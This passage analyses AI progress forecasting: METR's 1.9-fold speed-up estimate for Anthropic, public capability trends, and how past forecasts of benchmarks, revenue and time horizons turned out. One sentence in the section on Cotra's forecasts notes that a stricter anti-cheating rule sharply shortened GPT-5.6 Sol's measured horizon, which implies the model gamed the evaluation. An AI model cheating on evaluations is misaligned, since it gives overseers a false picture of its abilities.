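METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It looked at data, computing power for training and experiments, and ideas for better algorithms. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it is not confident in the result.

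### How far to trust the estimate

Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Even people who saw all of that material could interpret much of it in several ways. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers know that METR saw no obstacle but not how hard it was to rule one out.

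Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but his agreement adds little independent support because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may welcome signs of rapid progress.

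Another weakness is that the 1.9 is a ratio, so slow progress before October 2025 would raise it, as would fast progress since. METR lists an unusually low early growth rate among the reasons its estimate might be too high. It also warns that the AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check. Models had done far worse on METR's judgement tasks than on coding, and a faster rise in the AECI does not show that they are catching up on judgement.

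METR also lists reasons the figure could be higher. Some growth rates had recently risen further, and the AECI has at times grown more slowly than models' real-world effects. The pace could increase again if Anthropic automates more kinds of research.

Anthropic's own estimates rose during the autumn. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document published with the model in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. Infobae reports that METR attributed its higher figure, 1.9, to including newer models that Anthropic had not released. The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 does not show that the pace itself rose by a quarter in a few weeks, because the 1.5 was a minimum and the data changed between estimates.

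METR's data included three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October. thezvi observes that these models make it hard to maintain that progress took a single step up with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise continued at the same rate, which someone could argue from the public models alone. Including unreleased models also requires analysts to date old and new models in the same way, because a model's training ends some time before its release. If they dated the old models by release and the new ones by the end of training, a two-month gap between those dates would make a year of steady progress look 1.2 times as fast.

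### Why the public figures look steadier

The public ECI shows much less change. Epoch AI first estimated the trend at 15 points a year and later at 14. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the highest score rose by about 16 points a year.

The start date matters as well. GPT-5 Pro, the leader in October 2025, scored about 150.3, so the record rose by 16.7 points in the next eleven months, or about 18 a year. That is 1.3 times the trend, although GPT-5 Pro was 2.2 points below the trend line and GPT-6 Astra was 1.7 above it. If all the leading developers had sped up to 1.9 times the trend, the record would have risen by about 24 points in those eleven months. The public data are consistent with a modest speed-up across the industry but not with a doubling.

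Time horizons also suggest that the pace of progress has not doubled. If models had improved at twice METR's rate for 2024 onwards, horizons would have doubled about every 44 days, and the best model's horizon would have risen from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to more than 400 hours by September. METR's November results put GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. The two measurements come from different sets of tasks, but that is unlikely to account for a tenfold gap.

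One explanation for Anthropic's faster gains is that it was catching up. On the public index, its models gained 12.5 points between Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 23 points a year. But Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.3 points below the trend line for record-setting models, and Claude Fable 5 was half a point above it. Almost 40% of the gain therefore came from catching up with the trend and slightly passing it. If the period ends with Claude Opus 5 in July instead, Anthropic's rate falls to 17 points a year, close to OpenAI's rate of 16 between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-6 Astra.

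METR's own comparison also suggests that part of the effect is specific to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

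The figures can fit together if Anthropic started out behind. Suppose its models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, while the best public models gained 15 throughout. Anthropic would have sped up by a factor of 1.9 with no change in the public trend. Once its models were in front, a continued gain of 19 points a year would steepen the public trend too, provided Anthropic released them. Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026, so if METR's figure reflects a lasting change, the public index should begin to rise faster during 2027.

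Unreleased models can explain some of the remaining difference. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, argues that the acceleration is visible only when they are included. If he is right, the public trend lags behind what developers' models can do, and it would look steady for longer if the gap between internal and released models grew.

Industry-wide totals can mislead in the opposite direction. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth rose as Anthropic's share did, without either company having to speed up. If one company grows 3.5-fold every year and another tenfold, and the faster one starts with a tenth of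 their combined revenue, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep its old growth rate once it earns most of the industry's revenue. If it can, the industry's overall growth will have sped up. Similarly, a company that improves its models' capabilities faster than its rivals changes the overall trend only if it keeps that pace after it has passed them.

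### What faster progress would do to a forecast

The effect on time horizons can be very large. Start with 15 ECI points a year and the rule of thumb that Naam cites, by which the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. Then:

growth in one year = 2^(15 × speed-up / 5)

The table applies this to METR's measured figure and to both ends of its overall range. The last column starts from the 4-hour horizon that Naam gives for Claude Mythos Preview.

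| Speed-up | Points gained in a year | Doublings | Growth in the 80% horizon | A 4-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 3 | 8-fold | 32 hours |
| 1.3 | 19.5 | 3.9 | 15-fold | 60 hours |
| 1.9 | 28.5 | 5.7 | 52-fold | 208 hours |
| 3 | 45 | 9 | 512-fold | 2,048 hours |

If progress did not speed up, an agent would go from doing tasks that take half a working day to tasks that take most of a working week. If progress were three times as fast, it would reach tasks that take about a working year.

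These are scenarios, because the calculation rests on assumptions that nobody has tested together. METR measured the speed-up for Anthropic's models on Anthropic's index, but the table applies it to the public frontier. The frontier's pace of 15 points a year already includes any acceleration that has reached released models, so multiplying it by 1.9 could count some of that acceleration twice. The table also assumes that the new pace stays constant for a year. Its figures are too low if the feedback grows stronger, and too high if Anthropic's gains since October 2025 were mostly catching up.

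Converting to hours adds more uncertainty because the five-point rule comes from models with much shorter horizons and may not hold for longer ones. With a speed-up of 1.9, four points per doubling gives 140-fold growth, while six gives 27-fold.

METR also attached no probability to the range from 1.3 to 3, so a forecaster cannot treat 15-fold and 512-fold as the ends of an 80% interval. Turning the scenarios into a forecast would require giving each one a probability, including the case with no speed-up. For released models, the steady public data are a reason to give substantial weight to no speed-up or a speed-up of 1.3. A forecast of what exists inside Anthropic should give more weight to a speed-up of 1.9.

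thezvi goes further and suggests that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The same article quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may come close to full automation by the end of that year. Both projections assume that the parts of research AI now does badly will yield as quickly as the parts it does well. McCandlish's summary of METR's findings is that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so past caution on this question was not a safe guide either.

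### What could slow progress

METR found that computing power did not cause the speed-up, but steady growth in its supply may still account for much of the underlying trend. If half of the 15 points a year comes from this growth, halving the growth rate would slow progress by almost four points a year. The other sources of progress would then have to contribute 1.5 times as much to make up for it.

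The supply of computing power depends on chips and the electricity to run them. Factories and large power connections take years to build, so projects already under way largely determine what developers can use next year. This makes METR's finding of no clear limit within 12 months easier to believe than the same claim about 2029. Developers also need rising revenue or investment to buy more chips. Revenue that grew eightfold a year would be 512 times as large after three years, so growth at that rate cannot last long.

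A chip shortage could slow experiments before it slows the largest training runs. If agents give researchers ten times as many ideas ready to test but the number of chips only doubles, many experiments will have to wait. Faster coding would then help little, as in the project that spent half its time waiting.

Developers may also slow down on purpose. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. OpenAI's training pauses show that a company can stop for a time, but a lasting slowdown would require rivals to slow down too. METR's assessment, which covers the weeks before and after Amodei's call, found that Anthropic was moving at about twice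 its old speed in October.

A supply problem would appear first in published figures for cloud companies' capital spending, chipmakers' data-centre sales and the power capacity of new data centres, probably months before it affected models. A change in the pace of capability gains would appear in the slope of the ECI and in METR's doubling time, which was about 3.6 months in November. The doubling time would fall below two months if released models began to improve twice as fast, while a rise towards seven months would bring it back near the figure METR first published for 2019–2025.

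Deliberate pacing is harder to see in these series. If developers keep training models but delay releasing them, the public trend flattens while capabilities inside the companies continue to grow, and a later batch of releases could look like a sudden acceleration. Only data on unreleased models can distinguish delayed releases from a real change in the pace of progress. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis of its speed of progress. An outside assessment repeated every few months, with the same index and the same way of dating models, would be more useful for forecasting than another single estimate.

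## How past forecasts of agent capability have turned out

Several groups published numerical forecasts for the end of 2025 and the end of 2026, and readers can now check many. Forecasters came close on most benchmark scores but greatly underestimated revenue and time horizons. They overestimated some things, most clearly performance on a popular coding benchmark and how much the public would worry about AI.

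### How to score a forecast

The best way to measure a forecast's error depends on the quantity being forecast. For a percentage, the simplest measure is the difference in points. A forecast of 60% is 13 points too low if the best model scores 73%. Log-odds give a fairer comparison between benchmarks, because on that scale going from 81% to 88% is about as large a step as going from 60% to 73%.

For a growing quantity, such as revenue or a time horizon, use the ratio of outcome to forecast, or its logarithm:

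error in doublings = log₂(outcome / forecast)

A forecast of 20 hours is one doubling too low if the actual figure is 40 hours. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time converts the error into calendar time, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months, this forecast was 3.6 months behind.

Many forecasters grade yes-or-no predictions with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

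Interval forecasts can be tested by their calibration over many forecasts. Their width matters too, because very wide intervals almost always contain the outcome but are not useful. Comparing any score with that of a very simple forecast, such as no change since last year, also helps.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest asked the public to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 respondents. The forecasts in the table are the medians of the respondents' median forecasts.

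| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is a human expert's result) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
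| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low by a factor of 1.9 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | Too high by a factor of 3.2 |

The respondents were fairly junior and expected AI to advance quickly. Of the 73% who reported professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

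On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecasts missed by 10 points on average. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. A forecast of no further change after that would have missed by 30 points on average across the four benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the respondents did only slightly better than a forecast of no change, missing by 7 points rather than 9.

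The close result on FrontierMath may be partly due to luck. About a third of the people on the survey's leaderboard answered before o3, when the best score was 2%, and the rest answered after it had risen to 24%. The median forecast of 40% combines predictions made from both starting points.

The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, in both points and log-odds. Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations and found two likely causes. Some respondents based their forecasts on how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking benchmark because the scores would draw scrutiny.

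Respondents argued that scores on SWE-bench Verified would keep rising because developers were tuning their models for the benchmark and because scores usually climb quickly once they pass the middle of the scale. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and is puzzled that the score stopped at 81%. One possible explanation is that all the models in Epoch AI's own runs had together solved only 87% of the problems, so for a forecast of 88% to come true, a single model would have had to solve slightly more than all of them combined.

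Even for the near-perfect RE-Bench forecast, the outcome is uncertain. The score of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's average on five of the seven problems, and Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. Some respondents also forecast values above 1.82, the average of the highest scores that the benchmark's designers thought possible. Those respondents had probably not looked up the limit.

AI Digest also asked whether the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models would rise. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, 65% for the same rise in autonomy, and 30% that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three rose. The forecasts' Brier scores were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, which is about the same as the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. A model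 could reach high risk on weapons by inventing new threats, which many respondents argued would not happen, or by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, which GPT-5.2 appears to have done. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

The revenue forecast was 0.9 doublings too low. About half of this error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given $22 billion from the correct starting point, while actual growth was about 4.8 times. Some respondents may also have forecast the year's total revenue instead of December's revenue multiplied by twelve, but few of the written explanations suggest this.

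The same respondents who underestimated revenue expected public concern to grow about fivefold, but it grew by about 50%. Some had predicted that job losses and safety worries would move AI up the list of national problems within the year.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted faster gains on benchmarks than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, so one year's benchmark scores gave little evidence about which group's timeline is right.

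### The panels for 2026

AI Digest's survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January, covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI progress, helped to design both this survey and the earlier one. Two of its staff, Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen, came 10th and 16th of 413 in the earlier survey, helped by higher forecasts on Cybench and lower ones on public concern. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified and Larsen on RE-Bench, where both had expected faster progress than occurred.

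Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for the experts, 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the public.

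On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. (Naam gives 4 hours for the same model.) METR's figure already exceeded the public's median forecast for the whole year and was only 18 minutes short of the experts' median.

The experts' forecast implies a doubling time of 216 days, since growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours is 1.2 doublings in 255 days. The superforecasters' median implies 209 days. Both are close to the 207 days that Kwa and colleagues had estimated for 2019 to early 2025, although in January METR had published much shorter doubling times for recent models, including 131 days for models since 2023. At that rate, the forecast would have been 5.8 hours.

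The final answer will probably be well above all three medians. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about a working week. Earlier models' 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which would put Astra's 80% horizon between 7 and 10 hours. Even with a gap as large as Claude Opus 4.5's, it would be 3.6 hours.

The panel also forecast when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median expert chose 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. By the same rough conversion, GPT-6 Astra may have reached it in September 2026.

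Forecasts for 2026 by METR's own staff were not much higher. In an informal poll in late 2025, they gave an average probability of 68% that the longest 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. Interpolating between these answers gives a median of about 22 hours. Only 10 people answered one question and 12 the other, and about half the respondents were technical researchers.

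A working week is longer than both thresholds, so the Brier scores are 0.10 for the first question and 0.50 for the second. The staff made their answers conditional on METR still reporting a comparable measure, which they thought about 60% likely because the suite had so few tasks longer than eight hours. Kinniment and colleagues published new horizons in November, but only after METR had added much longer tasks. Anyone who considers the new suite a different measure could leave both questions unscored.

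### Ajeya Cotra's forecast and its revision

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who now works at METR, came third in the 2025 survey. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40. Seven weeks later, she raised her estimate to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

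In January, she started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised the figure only to 24 hours because it was unclear whether the faster pace of recent models would last.

Cotra reconsidered after Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February. Because the confidence interval was so wide, she looked at the individual tasks rather than taking the number literally. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

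Her second reason was evidence from outside METR's suite. Agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and had moved a large game to a new platform, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results had flaws but were better than most people had expected and than the measured horizons suggested. These projects had unusually exact specifications, and she thought agents' time horizon on such work had already passed 100 hours. With ten more months of rapid progress ahead, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks.

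Cotra also doubted whether METR could measure such a horizon and whether the result would mean much. She argued that longer projects are easier to divide. Several people cannot usefully share a one-hour task such as fixing a failing test, because each step depends on everything before it. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has parts, but they affect one another so much that one person working alone is probably fastest. But a month-long project often goes faster when a team writes down a design and divides the work, and a project of several years almost always needs to be divided.

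Long projects may therefore consist largely of shorter tasks, just as a school test with a hundred questions is a hundred short tasks. If that were completely true, an agent that reliably handled 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size. Some agents would plan and assign the work, others would do it, and written records would replace a shared memory. Horizons of 200 and 2,000 hours would then describe much the same ability.

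She expects this to work only partly, because people on a large project rely on an understanding of the whole that the task list doesn't capture. Dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs this understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than people do, so the approach could work for a surprisingly large class of software. One of her colleagues at METR has suggested measuring a project's difficulty by how long a large team would need, since a team would finish faster if the work could be divided.

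The table compares the forecasts for the 50% horizon at the end of 2026, including the extrapolation from METR's January data worked through above.

| Forecast | Made | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff poll | Late 2025 | about 22 hours (interpolated) | – |
| Cotra, first forecast | 14 January 2026 | 24 hours | 15–40 hours (20th to 80th percentile) |
| Extrapolation from three data windows | End of January 2026 | 50 hours | 17–144 hours (10th to 90th percentile) |
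| Cotra, revised | 5 March 2026 | over 100 hours | – |

GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about 40 hours in September was already 0.7 doublings above Cotra's first median and roughly at her 80th percentile. If horizons reach about 85 hours at the end of the year, as projected earlier, her first forecast would be 1.8 doublings too low. Her revised forecast would be slightly too high, because the same projection doesn't pass 100 hours until late January 2027. Even a well-calibrated forecaster should see outcomes above the 80th percentile one time in five, so one such outcome doesn't prove poor calibration.

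Two weaknesses in the comparison favour her first forecast. The new suite may give longer horizons than the old one for the same model, and a stricter rule on cheating can greatly shorten a horizon, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Cotra's forecast of the Epoch Capabilities Index, made on the same day, has held up much better. She expected the best score to rise from 154 in January to 169 by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September, and Epoch AI's trend line reaches about 170 on 31 December. Her two forecasts were slightly inconsistent. As a rule of thumb, the time horizon doubles with every five index points, so a 15-point gain means three doublings, which would have raised Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 4 hours 49 minutes to 39 hours. The rule describes the 80% horizon, but she could still have seen from the comparison that her 24-hour forecast was low for the progress she expected.

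The year before, she had erred in the other direction. She overestimated progress on every benchmark in the 2025 survey except FrontierMath, and she had answered a week before o3 appeared. A forecaster who corrects for one year's error may therefore make a larger one the next year.

Some of her other January forecasts are closer to what a person hiring an agent wants to know. She was about 80% confident that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party for around 20 guests, including invitations, food and budget, and equally confident that it would not be able to organise a typical wedding for 100. These forecasts are harder to check than forecasts of benchmark scores because nobody regularly tests AI on party planning. Cotra said she would rely on the judgement of well-informed friends where no test existed.

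### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over more and more of its own research. In the story, coding becomes fully automated in 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. The scenario included many numbers that readers could check later.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that, overall, events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the pace of the AI 2027 scenario.

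That figure depends on how the forecasters averaged. Grouping the predictions by subject first gives between 0.58 and 0.66, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The forecasters prefer the grouped version because 7 of the 15 separate predictions concern computing power, which mostly kept pace with the scenario. That reason is sensible, but they were grading their own work, and treating each prediction separately would have made the scenario look considerably more accurate.

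The worst benchmark prediction was again for SWE-bench Verified. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The authors also judged that AI was speeding up research less than they had predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping at the start.

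The grade for time horizons depends on which published line one uses. The 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasting model in which full automation of coding arrives in early 2027. But the graph originally published contained an error and showed a much steeper line, and the horizon grew only 0.66 times as fast as that line.

The steep line affected how people judged the scenario. A commenter replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out that the graph had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and considered this strong evidence against the model behind the scenario. The commenter described the graph accurately, and Claude Opus 4.5's horizon in December was still only 27 minutes, but a correct graph would have predicted a horizon much shorter than four hours.

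The story's descriptions of ordinary life with agents were more accurate than its numbers. It predicted that agents would be impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice, that few people would adopt personal assistants, and that coding agents would begin to change programmers' work. The authors judge all of this broadly right. But they overestimated how far ahead the leading company would be. In the story, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas the authors put the actual lead among top American companies at no more than two months.

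In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the AI 2027 scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and put reality at 70% to 90% of its pace. Part of the rise may come from their removal of old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which AI 2027 had done badly. They also recorded a clear miss. The scenario has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and they report that this had not happened.

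### How the AI Futures dates moved

The scenario's dates never exactly matched its authors' forecasts. When they published it, Eli Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2030, while the group's model gave December 2028. The authors moved their forecasts later during 2025.

In December 2025 the group released a new forecasting model, which predicted the automated coder for May 2031 and superintelligence for July 2034. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る*, a Japanese commentary, described this as a delay of about four years and attributed it to the model's more realistic treatment of electricity, data centres and chips. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, objected that their medians had shifted gradually. To reduce confusion, they changed the default assumptions on the model's website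 from Lifland's to those of Kokotajlo, who expects faster progress.

The forecast dates moved earlier during 2026. The table gives the median dates for an automated coder, which the group defines as an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
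| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mostly to METR's data. The revised suite showed faster growth, and new models continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, which led him to lower the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

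By August the group had added two methods that did not depend on time horizons. One extrapolates revenue. The other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In its simplest form, the forecaster assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate:

months to an automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 now and 20 for an automated coder, with a doubling time of five months. That gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which Anthropic's staff surveys suggested after an adjustment for Claude Mythos Preview, the date would be November 2027.

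All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors took as a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecast was robust. They revised it less than three months later. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. A company would rather rely on such AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the author who expected this soonest, had given even odds that it would happen before 2029.

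The forecasters also estimate that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of AI 2027. Their August model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. METR's staff had not expected much acceleration either, according to thezvi.

If METR is right, the August model was badly wrong, but METR's estimates of the speed-up and of AI's share in it were very uncertain. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR found that computing power for training did not grow faster, which is evidence against that explanation, though training is only one of the inputs. If AI's contribution is much smaller than 1.7, the August model may not have been far wrong.

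The new dates also vary with the method. Several simple extrapolations give the second half of 2027, while one based on employees' estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from keeping only the old model's runs that match METR's figure. With Kokotajlo's assumptions, fewer than one run in 25 reached that speed by November, so this estimate depends on a small share of the runs from a model that had just failed its test. A search for the model's error reached no firm conclusion.

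Forecasters should respond to evidence, even when that means large revisions. If they can predict the direction of their next revision, they should make it immediately, so a good series of forecasts moves in both directions. The AI Futures dates moved later in 2025, then earlier three times in a row in 2026. Three moves are too few to show that the forecasters habitually react too slowly.

Readers who act on such a forecast need its range as well as its median. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland's interval will be very hard to prove wrong, but it reflects how little he thinks anyone knows. Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically possible, so nobody will be able to score the dates directly if governments or developers slow it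 down.

### Where forecasters miss, and in which direction

Several groups overestimated progress on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. For the end of 2025, the AI Digest respondents forecast a score of 88% and Pimpale and colleagues forecast 87%, while AI 2027 forecast 85% by the middle of the year. The result was 81%. All three expected a score that was already high to keep rising quickly.

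The AI Digest respondents' errors are clearer in log-odds. Starting from the scores after o3, they expected gains of 0.7 to 1.5 units on the four percentage benchmarks. The actual gains were 0.5 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.8 on FrontierMath and 2.1 on both OSWorld and Cybench. The average forecast was only slightly low (1.1 units, against 1.4), but the gains varied much more between benchmarks than respondents had expected. A forecast for a single benchmark therefore needs a wider interval than a forecast for an average of many. Cotra's better result on the ECI is consistent with this.

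Almost all the errors in forecasts of time horizons and revenue were underestimates. These quantities compound, so using last year's growth rate when the rate has risen produces a large error. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel and Cotra both predicted growth close to the 2019–2025 pace. The mechanical extrapolation from January did better than either because it gave equal weight to three time windows, two of them recent. But it was not a real forecast, and an extrapolation from only the longest window would have done no better than Cotra.

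Forecasts look too high when compared with agents' work inside companies. Naam estimates from company data that agents reach an 80% success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and he calculates that the task length AI 2027 projected is more than 100 times too long. But AI 2027 forecast the length of tasks agents could complete on tests like METR's and warned that real work could be quite different, as Naam acknowledges. Its projection was too high for tests as well, though by much less than a factor of 100. Naam's comparison is a stronger objection to treating a forecast of test results as a forecast of work than to AI 2027 itself.

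These cases come from a small and unusual group of forecasters. AI Digest recruited its respondents through its newsletter and posts on X, and Epoch AI thinks they expected faster progress than almost anyone else. Even so, their revenue forecasts were too low. Ordinary managers might have been less accurate on Cybench but more accurate on SWE-bench Verified. People who publish detailed forecasts about AI also tend to think it will matter a great deal. Many know one another and use the same METR chart, so they are likely to make similar errors.

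The choice of questions also limits what these forecasts can show. Nearly all the capability questions concern tasks that a program can mark, because those questions are the easiest to settle. None of the forecasts described here covered judgement tasks like those on which agents did badly in METR's November update. Scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey also tend to rise together, so five good forecasts in one year are more like one or two independent successes.

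Progress was fast in both years. A forecaster who concludes from them that time horizon estimates should always be higher would guess too high in the first year that progress slows.

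## From test results to work in an organisation

METR's November measurements suggest that GPT-6 Astra succeeds about half the time on test tasks that take a person a working week. Yet in October, agents at OpenAI, which built the model, completed only 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours on their own. Both figures may be correct, because test tasks differ from real ones, and METR and OpenAI estimate human working time differently.

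### What benchmark tasks leave out

As Lee points out, most benchmarks use self-contained tasks with clear goals and results that are easy to verify. Tasks at work often depend on other tasks or other people. Their goals can change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

A company might ask an agent for a report on late payments. A benchmark version of this task would supply the data, define "late" and include a program to score the answer. At the company, the agent may have to discover that one of two databases is out of date and that a large customer has special terms. A long-serving employee would know both facts, but the agent has to find them or guess. If it guesses wrong, the report will still look finished. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's researchers have the same problem,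 because work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

Training adds to the difference, because benchmark designers prefer tasks that a computer can score, and those are also the easiest to train agents on. METR's judgement tasks, on which models did badly in November, are an exception.

Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, tested agents on research with no answer key. They gave the agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power. The agents proposed directions that impressed the expert reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The researchers who wrote the original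 papers rejected both results.

Two cases can't establish a success rate. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. But the agents responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach, a weakness that a test with a fixed answer might never reveal.

Agents may still improve at messy work as quickly as at tidy work. Kwa and colleagues found similar rates of improvement on the messier and tidier halves of their original suite, according to a review of the paper on emptysqua.re. If that holds more widely, a benchmark can overstate what agents can do today and still accurately measure how fast they are improving.

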